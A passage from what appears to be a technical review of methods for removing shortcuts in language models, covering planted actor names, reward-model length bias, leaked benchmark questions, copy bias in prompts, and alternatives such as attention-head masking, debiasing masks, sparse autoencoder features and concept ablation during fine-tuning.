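Both pruned models gain four points overall. Model A improves equally on the set where the cue helps and the set where it misleads, so it relies on the cue as much as before and must have improved for another reason. Model B loses a little on the first set and gains a lot on the second, as one would expect if pruning had weakened the shortcut. The accuracies that Ali, Katz and colleagues report for BoolQ and SST-2 can't show which of these outcomes occurred.

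Removing a shortcut can lower overall accuracy. If the cue agreed with the label on 95% of the items, the intact model would score 88.5% and model B 87.5%. A search that selects for accuracy would then reject model B, although it relies less on the shortcut.

A badly damaged model that guesses on every item also has a gap of zero, so researchers should report the accuracy on each set as well as the gap. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, and the easiest way to avoid this is to change only the cue in each item. If the cue only ever suggests "yes", the correct answer is "yes" for every agreement item and "no" for every conflict item, so a model that simply prefers "yes" will show a gap. Using one cue for each label balances the two sets and largely cancels this effect.

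### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran an experiment that meets these conditions. They shortened film reviews to two sentences around an actor's name and changed some of the names in the training data so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. Each of about 10,000 test reviews appears in three versions, with the original name, the "good" actor's name or the "bad" actor's name.

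The planted names appeared in only about 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, yet accuracy fell by 33 points when the name pointed to the wrong label. The drop was 11 points at 0.1% and 72 points at 1%, where the model got nearly all such reviews wrong. The effect was weaker but still present when a name sometimes appeared with the other label.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to trace the shortcut. They ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a random name, then copied activations from the second run into the first along selected connections. The connections that most changed the margin between the labels ran through a few attention heads in late layers. The feed-forward blocks, especially the first, supplied these heads with information about the name, but none had a significant direct effect on the label. When the researchers copied only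 this pathway's activations for the "bad" actor into reviews with a random name, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the planted name itself. The pathway therefore carries more than half, but not all, of the shortcut's effect.

They then switched off the heads that pushed most strongly towards either label. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Review | Name agrees with label | Original name | Name conflicts with label |
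|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97.7 → 89.4 | 82.5 → 82.2 | 62.9 → 81.4 |
| Negative | 88.7 → 74.8 | 72.5 → 73.1 | 31.6 → 61.8 |
| Average | 93.2 → 82.1 | 77.5 → 77.7 | 47.3 → 71.6 |

The gap fell from about 46 points to 10.5, while accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the heads carried the shortcut, and testing the edited model only on ordinary reviews would not have revealed the effect. Some of the shortcut remains, since putting the "good" actor in a negative review still lowers accuracy by about 11 points.

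The experiment suggests that a shortcut can pass through several kinds of component, so a search restricted to the feed-forward neurons of one layer could miss much of it. But the experiment involved attention heads in a small model that had learnt one task, so it doesn't show that pruning neurons in a chat model would work as well.

Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether attribution to input words can detect planted names. Integrated gradients separated planted names from random ones less well than two other methods, one of which used the attention heads directly. This doesn't establish how well integrated gradients ranks neurons, but it is a reason to test the ranking on a known shortcut.

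### Length bias in reward models

A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chat models. Reward models often give higher scores to longer responses, even when those responses are worse. Length is easy to measure, so nobody has to plant this cue.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to reduce this preference and four others, for more paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each cue, they ranked neurons (including units in the attention blocks) by the correlation between their activation and the amount of the cue in the response. They then fixed the activations of the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest at the median over 500 pairs of responses. This is close to mean ablation, and it worked better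 than setting the activations to zero.

They report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better response is longer (the agreement set) and pairs in which it is shorter (the conflict set). The results for FsfairX, the larger of the two models they edited, include two methods that correct only the final score. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character, while the regression method estimates how much of the score is due to length and subtracts that.

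| FsfairX | Better response longer | Better response shorter | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.14 | 77.93 | 17.21 | 86.68 |
| Neurons fixed at median | 95.25 | 78.02 | 17.23 | 86.80 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 8.33 | 89.67 |
| Length regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 7.50 | 90.08 |

Fixing the neurons raised overall accuracy slightly but did not change the gap, as with pruned model A in the invented example. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that their method reduces reliance on such cues without a trade-off between the two sets. For length in FsfairX, there was no trade-off because accuracy barely changed on either set.

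Correcting the score cut the gap by more than half and gained about three points overall, but this approach can overshoot. RM-Bench, another test, has an easy part in which the better response is also the more stylish one, and a hard part in which it is the plainer one. Length regression lowered FsfairX's accuracy on the easy part from 88.43% to 59.64% and raised it on the hard part from 49.82% to 80.07%, so the corrected model leaned towards plain responses instead. Fixing neurons again changed little for FsfairX, but it narrowed the gap for GRM, the smaller reward model, from 41.0 to 38.6 points. This method edited 1.7% of GRM's neurons but only 0.085% of FsfairX's, which may explain the difference.

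Shinoda and colleagues selected these neurons because they correlate with the cue. The small effect on the gap suggests that the model's output depends little on them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. They chose k for each cue using the same 500 pairs. If they based that choice on overall accuracy, they had no particular reason to pick a value that gave a smaller gap.

They also used the reward models to select training examples for chat models. When FsfairX chose between responses of different lengths, it picked the longer one 63.19% of the time before the edit and 63.35% after. Yet a Llama 3 model trained on the edited model's choices did better on AlpacaEval, which compares its responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.78% to 39.49%. A weaker preference for length in the training data can't explain this improvement, because that preference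 hadn't weakened.

### Leaked test questions

In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions, then tried to remove the resulting inflation from the models' scores. Success therefore means lowering accuracy to what the models would achieve without that training. The paper uses the term "shortcut neurons", though the shortcut in these models is largely memory of the answers.

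They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 25,000 items each. The contaminated models' training data included 657 questions, half of the GSM8K test set, either as written or in paraphrase. The clean models saw only general instructions, from a collection called OpenOrca, or instructions mixed with other mathematics problems. The search for neurons combines two scores:

1. The comparison score measures how differently a neuron behaves in a contaminated model and a clean one on the leaked data. It is S = √((1/n) Σₓ (a_con(x) − a_clean(x))²), where a(x) is the neuron's activation at the last token of question x and n is the number of questions.
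2. The causal score measures what happens when a group of neurons takes on the activations of the base model, which has had none of this fine-tuning. It is C = (A_con − A′_con) + 1 − (A_clean − A′_clean), where A is accuracy before the replacement and A′ is accuracy after it. The score is high if the contaminated model loses accuracy and the clean one doesn't. To save time, they score neurons in groups of 512.

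The method keeps the top 5,000 neurons, which is 1.4% of those in Llama 2 7B. It runs the base model and the tested model on the same text. At each step, it replaces the tested model's activations at those neurons with the base model's values, rather than with zeros as in pruning.

The table gives accuracy on the 657 leaked questions before and after overwriting.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
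|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5 → 18.5 | 40.0 → 40.0 |
| OpenOrca only | 20.2 → 21.5 | 42.5 → 43.0 |
| Leaked questions, once | 40.5 → 27.0 | 58.5 → 42.0 |
| Leaked questions, five times | 80.0 → 30.2 | 88.7 → 45.6 |
| Paraphrased questions, five times | 46.5 → 26.8 | 56.1 → 43.3 |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0 → 28.5 | 49.6 → 45.3 |

In Llama 2, training on the leaked questions five times raised the score 61.5 points above the base model's, and overwriting 1.4% of the neurons removed 49.8 points of that gain. The clean model's score changed by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

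The method partly guarantees this result. The causal score selects neurons for which overwriting lowers the contaminated model's accuracy but not the clean model's. The replacement values also come from a model that has never seen the questions. If Zhu and colleagues overwrote every activation in the network, the contaminated model would turn into the base model and score 18.5%, whatever the cause of its high score. They expect a contaminated model to perform about as well as the base model after the replacement. The method doesn't guarantee that so few neurons would be enough.

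Better evidence comes from models that were not used to choose the neurons. One such model had been trained five times on leaked questions from MAWPS, another set of word problems. Replacing the values of the neurons found with GSM8K also lowered this model's MAWPS score, from 83.2% to 38.5%, compared with 29.1% for the base model. This answers the objection about selection, but the replacement values still come from the base model.

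A public model called Llama-2-7b-gsm8k helps answer the second objection. Its name suggests that its developers trained it on GSM8K, but its score went from 34.0% to 34.5% after the neurons were overwritten. If overwriting simply undid fine-tuning, the score should have fallen towards the base model's 18.5%. Zhu and colleagues also plot the results of overwriting random neurons, which is the right comparison for this objection, but they discuss only the results for the selected neurons. Setting the selected neurons to zero or to their averages would also be a useful test, since neither would bring in the base model's behaviour.

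The fall from 35.0% to 28.5% is harder to interpret, because this model learnt from GSM8K's official training questions, which are separate from the test questions. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model had adapted to the benchmark's format and that overwriting removed an unfair advantage. But training on school mathematics problems can also teach a model to solve them, so overwriting may have removed some of that skill.

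The evidence is mixed. On MAWPS, overwriting raised this model's score from 39.9% to 45.2%, which suggests the model hadn't lost general skill at word problems. However, the OpenOrca model's starting score on MAWPS is 23.2% in one table and 32.0% in another, so a five-point change on that benchmark is weak evidence. Llama-2-7b-gsm8k, which may have had similar training, lost nothing on GSM8K. After overwriting, the model trained without the leaked questions scores 28.5% and the one trained on them five times scores 30.2%. The method removes most of the advantage from the leak but doesn't distinguish these two models.

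The half of the GSM8K test set that stayed out of training would be a useful control. Leaked and unleaked questions have the same format and come from the same source, so skill and familiarity with the format should help equally on both. Only memory of the leaked questions should produce a gap in accuracy. If the selected neurons carry only that memory, overwriting them should lower accuracy on the leaked half to the level of the unleaked half, without changing accuracy on the unleaked half. Zhu and colleagues test accuracy only on the leaked half and compare it with scores on other benchmarks.

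Repeating the experiment with Llama 3 8B required finding a new set of neurons. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 67.9% in the model trained five times on leaked questions. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 61.0%. The paper cautions that shortcut neurons differ greatly between architectures.

### Copying answers from the prompt

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2026) is the work most similar to the BoolQ experiments, and is by Ali, Wolf and Titov, three of the four researchers who ran them. They prune neurons in one layer using integrated gradients, but they start from a specific shortcut, copying an answer from the solved examples in the prompt.

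They look for the neurons responsible with a task in which the model counts the vowels in a word. Each prompt has two solved examples with different answers, and the correct answer for the new word matches neither, so copying is always wrong. This makes the whole dataset a conflict set. For each neuron, they apply integrated gradients to the absolute difference between the probability of a copied answer and that of the correct answer:

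|P(copied answer) − P(correct answer)|

They average the scores over 300 prompts and use another 100 to choose which layer to prune and how much of it, between 1% and 10%. They then use the same pruned model for every other task. The BoolQ and SST-2 experiments did not test a pruned model on other tasks.

The pruned models usually did better on 18 other tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, with the largest gains when the prompt had few examples. With one example, OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, went from 24% to 51% on converting letters to uppercase. They also compared their score with two alternatives on three small models and two tasks, using one to four examples. Averaging the 24 results gives these gains:

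| How they chose the neurons | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copied answer compared with correct answer | 8.0 points |
| Highest probability of any answer | 2.6 points |
| At random | 0.2 points |

The second score resembles the one that Ali, Katz and colleagues used on BoolQ and SST-2, except that theirs used the largest logit instead of a probability. Nearly all of its 2.6-point gain came from one model on one task. The comparison covers small models on simple tasks, but it suggests a score works better when it targets a particular error.

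Pruning also seems to have reduced copying itself. On an object-counting task, copied answers made up 10% to 24% of Llama 3 8B's errors before pruning, depending on the number of examples, and 4% to 15% afterwards. If pruning had reduced all types of error by the same proportion, this share would have stayed the same.

Some of these answers may match an example by chance, but when counting vowels, the model copied far more often than chance would predict. With one example and possible counts from 1 to 8, a wrong answer picked at random would match the example one time in seven, whereas 83.5% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers matched it.

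The pruned neurons don't seem necessary for copying in general. On tests where the model must find and reproduce information from a long text, a pruned Llama 3.1 scored 98.2%, compared with 98.4% for the intact model. Ali, Wolf and Titov suggest that the neurons promote copying when the model is uncertain. The neurons may also have a broader role, since pruning neurons chosen with antonyms, or with people and their languages, instead of vowel counts also improved the models. It would help to test prompts in which an example does have the correct answer, because accuracy on those should improve less, or even fall, if pruning weakens copying.

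On SST-2, copying errors can't be distinguished from other errors when a prompt contains both a positive and a negative example, because every wrong label is also an example's label. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on two-example prompts was 88.1% before pruning and 89.8% after. With four or six examples, the difference was only 0.2 points. The larger gains on other tasks are better evidence for copying neurons.

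### Tests for BoolQ and SST-2

BoolQ and SST-2 have no planted cue, but researchers can build tests in which a suspected cue no longer predicts the label. Ali, Katz and colleagues used none of the following tests. Ali, Wolf and Titov didn't test SST-2 on edited sentences or reviews from other sources either.

**Contrast sets.** Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose testing models on small groups of closely related items. A researcher edits a test item just enough to change the correct label, leaving most surface cues in place. For the San Jose Sharks question, changing the passage so that the team won the finals would make the correct answer "yes" but keep the overlap between question and passage almost the same. For SST-2, changing "most compelling" to "least compelling" would reverse the label and keep most of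 the wording.

A model that relies only on overlap answers "yes" to both versions and gets one right, but so does a model that always prefers "yes". Lowering both margins by the same amount could therefore make both answers correct without removing a shortcut. To separate the two explanations, researchers should compare pairs with high and low overlap. Removing a constant preference should lower the margin about equally in both groups, while removing an overlap shortcut should lower it more where overlap is high.

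Contrast sets take time to write, and small ones give imprecise results. If accuracy is about 80% on two independent sets of 100 items each, the standard error of the accuracy gap between them is about 5.7 points. With 1,000 items in each, it is 1.8 points. A paired comparison of the intact and pruned models would measure the change in the gap more precisely.

**Natural perturbations** are realistic changes to a question or passage. *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020) provides a set of altered BoolQ questions, originally meant for training. Models trained on them were more robust to small variations and kept their accuracy on the original test set, provided that altering a question was moderately cheaper than writing a new one. If pruning removes a shortcut, the pruned model should also do better on such questions, and models trained on them would be a useful comparison.

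Edits can also make a question easier. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tests models similar to BERT on edited passages. Performance fell overall, but in 85 cases at least two models were wrong on the original passage and right after the edit. Some edits meant to improve a passage made the questions harder, while vandalism sometimes made them easier. The effect seemed to depend on where the edit fell in relation to the question. Researchers should therefore test the intact and pruned models on exactly the same edits and count changes in both directions. These results come from questions whose answers are spans of text, so the size of the effect may differ on BoolQ.

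**Passages removed or swapped.** Without the passage, a model can answer a BoolQ question only from memory, from cues in the question or by guessing. If pruning raises accuracy just as much without the passage, the gain doesn't come from better reading. Replacing the passage with one about another subject tests how the model interprets the prompt. A model that takes Ali, Katz and colleagues' prompt literally should switch to "no", because the new passage doesn't contain the answer, while a model that answers from memory should keep its original answer. If pruning makes these switches much less common, it may have changed how the model interprets the instruction.

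For the overlap cue, a researcher can also replace the passage with one that doesn't answer the question but shares either many or few words with it. A model with an overlap shortcut should predict "yes" more often when the replacement shares many words. This test compares rates of "yes" predictions rather than accuracy, so mistakes in the original BoolQ labels don't affect the comparison.

For SST-2, a researcher can choose neurons using Rotten Tomatoes excerpts and then test the pruned model on product reviews, restaurant reviews and longer film reviews. If the pruned neurons responded to a cue that misleads outside SST-2, pruning should improve accuracy at least as much on these reviews. A disappearing gain would suggest that pruning adapted the model to SST-2. A gain that persists is inconclusive because the same label preference could affect all the sources. The test therefore also needs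 the AUC or a comparison with a calibrated intact model.

**Planting tokens in the fine-tuning data** is the most direct test of whether the pruning method can remove a shortcut at all. Eshuijs and colleagues cite earlier work that tested methods for detecting shortcuts by planting artificial tokens, first names, pronouns and adjectives in training data. To test pruning instead, one could fine-tune Llama 3.1 on SST-2 after adding one meaningless token to some positive sentences and another to some negative ones. Every test sentence would then appear with no token, with the token that agrees with its label, and with the token that conflicts with it.

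How often the token is planted matters because the method uses only ten examples. A token in 0.3% of the training items, the rate that was enough to mislead GPT-2, would appear in a random set of ten only about 3% of the time. A token in 10% of the items would appear in about 65% of such sets. Even then, the token always agrees with the label in the training data, so removing its influence can't correct any errors on the ten examples or improve the accuracy that guides the search.

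Researchers should run the pruning method twice. The first run would use ten examples from the altered training data, to test the method as published. The second would use ten examples that all contain a token, and in half of them the token would conflict with the label. If only the second run narrows the gap, the method can remove a shortcut but needs examples in which the shortcut fails. Both runs should include random pruning with the same search, because conflict examples could also help a search over random neurons.

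Planting the token also lets researchers check which neurons the method finds. They can compare each neuron's activation on the same sentence with and without the token, then count how many of the neurons most responsive to the token the method pruned. Success would show that the method can remove a shortcut learnt during brief fine-tuning. A shortcut from pretraining may involve more neurons and overlap more with useful skills, so the BoolQ and SST-2 gains would still need separate tests.

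## Attention heads, subnetworks and learned features as alternatives

Pruning a neuron removes a shortcut cleanly only if the neuron does nothing else and no other neuron serves the same function. Neurons often fail both conditions, so some researchers instead remove attention heads, individual weights, or directions that span many neurons.

### How neurons share concepts

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses small artificial networks to explain why neurons are often hard to interpret. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept uses a combination of neurons and few concepts are present at once. As a result, one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports an example from a real language model, in which several neurons respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to other things, which differ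 from neuron to neuron, so only the neurons' combined activity singles out the phrase.

Suppose three neurons in a film-review classifier each add their activation to the margin for "positive". An actor's name, which is the shortcut, contributes (2, 2, 0) to their activations, and a word of praise contributes (2, 0, 4). A review with both has activations of (4, 2, 4) and a margin of 10, of which 4 comes from the name and 6 from the praise.

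| Edit | Activations left | Margin from name | Margin from praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 4) | 4 | 6 |
| Zero neuron 1 | (0, 2, 4) | 2 | 4 |
| Zero neurons 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Project out the name's direction | (1, −1, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Subtract the name's contribution | (2, 0, 4) | 0 | 6 |

Zeroing neuron 1 removes half of the shortcut and a third of the useful signal. Projection removes everything that lies along one direction:

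x′ = x − (x·v)v

Here x is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. In this example, projection does no better than zeroing two neurons, because the direction for the praise partly overlaps with the direction for the name. If the two directions were at right angles, projection would leave the praise untouched. Only the last edit is perfect, but it requires knowing how much of each activation came from the name.

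### Attention heads and learned masks

An attention head is a much coarser unit than a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, a head can write in 128 independent directions, compared with one for a neuron, so silencing a head risks removing more useful information. But heads move information between tokens, so a cue in the middle of a passage can affect the answer only through them. Heads carried much of the actor-name shortcut in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, and masking heads reduced label preference in Zhou and colleagues' work.

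A mask over individual weights is the finest option. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, looked for a subnetwork of BERT that resists shortcuts. Their method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT on a task in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
2. Train a weak model on the same task, on the assumption that it will learn only the easy cues. One version is a BERT that sees only 2,000 examples, and another is a tiny BERT with two layers.
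3. Give every weight in the frozen model a score, and adjust the scores by training on the task. Examples that the weak model already gets right count for less.
4. Set the weights whose scores fall below a threshold to zero.

They tested the inference model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. A model that relies on word overlap will conclude that "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer". They also built a negation set, in which the second sentence follows from the first but contains a word such as "not", which is associated with contradiction in the training data.

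| BERT model | MNLI | HANS | Negation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 84.38 | 61.97 | 78.47 |
| Mask, ordinary training loss | 83.15 | 64.16 | 77.87 |
| Mask, weak model with few examples | 81.85 | 68.69 | 75.58 |
| Mask, tiny weak model | 82.24 | 67.86 | 73.95 |
| Retrained, weak model with few examples | 81.02 | 67.06 | 74.82 |

The best mask gained 6.7 points on HANS and lost 2.5 on MNLI. Both results were slightly better than those from retraining the whole model with the same weak model. The control with the ordinary loss gained 2.2 points on HANS, so about a third of the improvement came from masking without targeting a shortcut.

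The rest may not all come from weaker reliance on overlap. The masks that helped on HANS hurt on the negation set, where the right answer is always that the second sentence follows. Both changes would occur if the model simply gave that answer less often. A similar pattern appears on PAWS, which tests whether the model can recognise paraphrases among sentence pairs with high overlap. With the tiny weak model, accuracy on pairs that are not paraphrases rose from 23.4% to 28.6%, but overall accuracy hardly moved (from 44.28% to 44.34%), so the model must have missed more true paraphrases. Weakening an overlap shortcut could also do this, since all the pairs have high overlap. Separating the two explanations would require testing pairs with low overlap as well.

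The masks removed more weights from the early layers and the attention blocks. Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention may be important in encoding the shortcuts. But they show where weights were removed for one shortcut-resistant mask and not for the control, so the pattern may only reflect where BERT has redundant weights.

The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but it needs 12 passes through the full training set, which makes it hard to apply to a chat model with no single source dataset.

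### Features that a person can judge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to make the perfect edit in the three-neuron example possible. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few features:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant and ε is what the SAE fails to capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature strengths or many active features. Switching off feature i subtracts fᵢvᵢ and leaves the other features in place, even when their directions overlap, but this works only if the SAE has found the right features.

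*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to remove a shortcut from a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A search scored by accuracy on such data is not rewarded for removing the shortcut, as is also the case when a planted token always agrees with the label.

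Their method, SHIFT, adds human judgement about which features to switch off. They trained the classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used integrated gradients to find the 67 SAE features that most affected its accuracy. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely. They switched off one feature that responded to female-related words and made "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". In all, they switched off 55 of the 67.

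The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's answers matched gender, ideally 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
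| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This is strong evidence that the removed features carried the shortcut, because the test breaks the link between gender and profession. Retraining on the original, biased data raised accuracy to the level of a classifier trained on balanced data, without bringing the shortcut back.

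*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, turns this kind of result into a score:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

The three accuracies are those after ablation, before ablation, and for the best possible classifier. For the profession column, the formula gives 0.86 for SHIFT before retraining and 0.44 for the neuron version.

It is less clear from the experiment how much a person must know about the shortcut in advance. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works without prior knowledge of the shortcut, but they had built the link with gender into the data themselves before they judged the features. An unfamiliar cue might be harder to recognise. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model. Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, but the features had already been filtered using information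 about the shortcut. SAEBench likewise selects features with a classifier trained to predict the shortcut, which automates the judging but requires someone to have already named and labelled the shortcut.

### Were the neuron baselines fair?

Marks and colleagues also planned a version of SHIFT that used neurons, but abandoned it because they couldn't interpret the neurons. In a separate exercise, people rated the interpretability of neurons and features from the biography task, giving the neurons an average of 36 out of 100 and the features 81.5.

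These results provide little evidence about the neurons that Ali, Katz and colleagues prune, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for a single entry in the output of a block or in the hidden state, not for a hidden unit of the feed-forward block. Comparing 55 neurons with 55 features also favours the features. In an earlier experiment on grammar, fewer than 100 features explained most of Pythia's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

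Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the grammar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with hidden units. The model has to choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". For a set of units C, they measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the margin for the correct verb when the model keeps only the units in C, no units (∅) or all of them (M), with every other unit fixed at its average. Hidden units needed sets about 100 times smaller than block outputs did. With integrated gradients, they still did slightly worse than SAE features. With RelP, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, they matched them, and about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness.

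So neurons did poorly in earlier work largely because of the choice of unit and score. Ali, Katz and colleagues might also have found smaller sets of neurons with a different score, although Eswar and colleagues found that integrated gradients worked better than relevance propagation for ranking rows by their effect on ordinary text.

### What learned features add

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of the features transcoders learn are copies of single neurons. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input using a few active features. Across 13 transcoders, the copies typically made up about half of all feature activity in late layers.

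The copies were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, each with about 32,000 features. Roughly 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. Because a second training run might not find the same feature, it is hard to justify calling an ablated feature "the shortcut".

Their results still give three reasons for caution about neurons:

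- A gated neuron can be active with a positive or a negative sign, and the two signs respond to different inputs. Pruning the neuron removes both, even if only one belongs to the shortcut.
- Neurons look consistent at their strongest activations, but respond to a wider mix of things at lower ones. Pruning removes the whole range.
- Neurons are poor detectors of specific phrases. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for the best neuron.

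An actor's name is usually a two-word phrase, so a learned feature may well be the better unit for that shortcut, but a few neurons might be enough for a cue such as general praise.

### Groups that span layers

Some concepts involve only a small group of neurons, spread over several layers. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons on ten million prompts, linked those that often scored highly on the same prompts, and tested the resulting groups on new text.

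One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured its effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical. Silencing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six, plus four others that are active on most text, and silencing the remaining 86,006 in the same layers gave only 0.053.

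The six neurons largely duplicate one another. On 100 prompts, with the rest of those layers still silenced, the average divergence was 0.06 with all six in place and at most 0.07 with any one removed. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, and also removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20.

Ali, Katz and colleagues' method prunes one layer at a time, so it could remove at most one of these six neurons and would probably have no effect on this behaviour. Their search would therefore fail to remove a shortcut with the same structure. In a less resilient group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

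Shilov and colleagues could explain at least one layer's contribution in this way on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The remaining prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons or on groups the method missed.

### Keeping a shortcut from being learned

It may be easier to prevent a shortcut than to remove it. Casademunt and colleagues proposed Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) in 2025. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the method as ablating, during fine-tuning, directions in the hidden state that someone has labelled with a concept.

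A simple case shows why this could work. Let x′ be the hidden state after projecting out a direction v, and suppose a later part of the model computes a score w·x′. The gradient of the training loss with respect to w is a multiple of x′, which has no component along v. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes w·v, the score's response to the unwanted concept. If the ablation stops after training, the model can use the concept as before, but it hasn't learnt to rely on it for the new task.

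The protection is incomplete if other directions also encode the concept. In the biography task, for example, removing a direction for pronouns might leave first names as a clue to gender. During training, projection also removes any useful signal along v, as in the three-neuron example.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes a method that does not need the label. It infers the direction from the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, then alters the gradients instead of the activations, so the concept stays available to the model. Because fine-tuning also changes weights in useful ways, a method without labels risks mistaking a skill the model should learn for the shortcut.

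Both approaches are useful to a developer who is about to fine-tune a model and suspects a problem in the data, but neither can remove a shortcut from a finished chat model.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Labels | Knowledge of the shortcut | Extra trained model | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning by Ali, Katz and colleagues | Ten, or more if a separate set guided the search | None | None | Neurons in one layer |
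| Debiasing masks | Full training set | None | A weak model | Weights throughout the network |
| SHIFT | Training set, even if the shortcut always agrees with the label | A person must recognise it | SAEs | Features in many layers |
| CAFT | Fine-tuning set | Someone must label its direction | Depends on how one finds the direction | Directions, during training only |

Pruning needs the least, but its test was also the weakest. Ali, Katz et al. did not use test sets on which the shortcut fails, whereas Meissner et al. and Marks et al. did. The biography test is the better of those two because it balances both professions and both genders, so a preference for one label can't produce the gain.

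A direct comparison would apply pruning, masks and SHIFT to the same model with a planted shortcut, such as SST-2 with an added token. Each method would remove as much as it can without losing more than one point of accuracy on sentences that lack the token, and the comparison would measure the remaining gaps between agreement and conflict sentences. This would be fairer than removing equal numbers of units, because a weight, a neuron and a feature differ so much in size. CAFT could be included by using it to train a fresh copy of the model on the same altered data.
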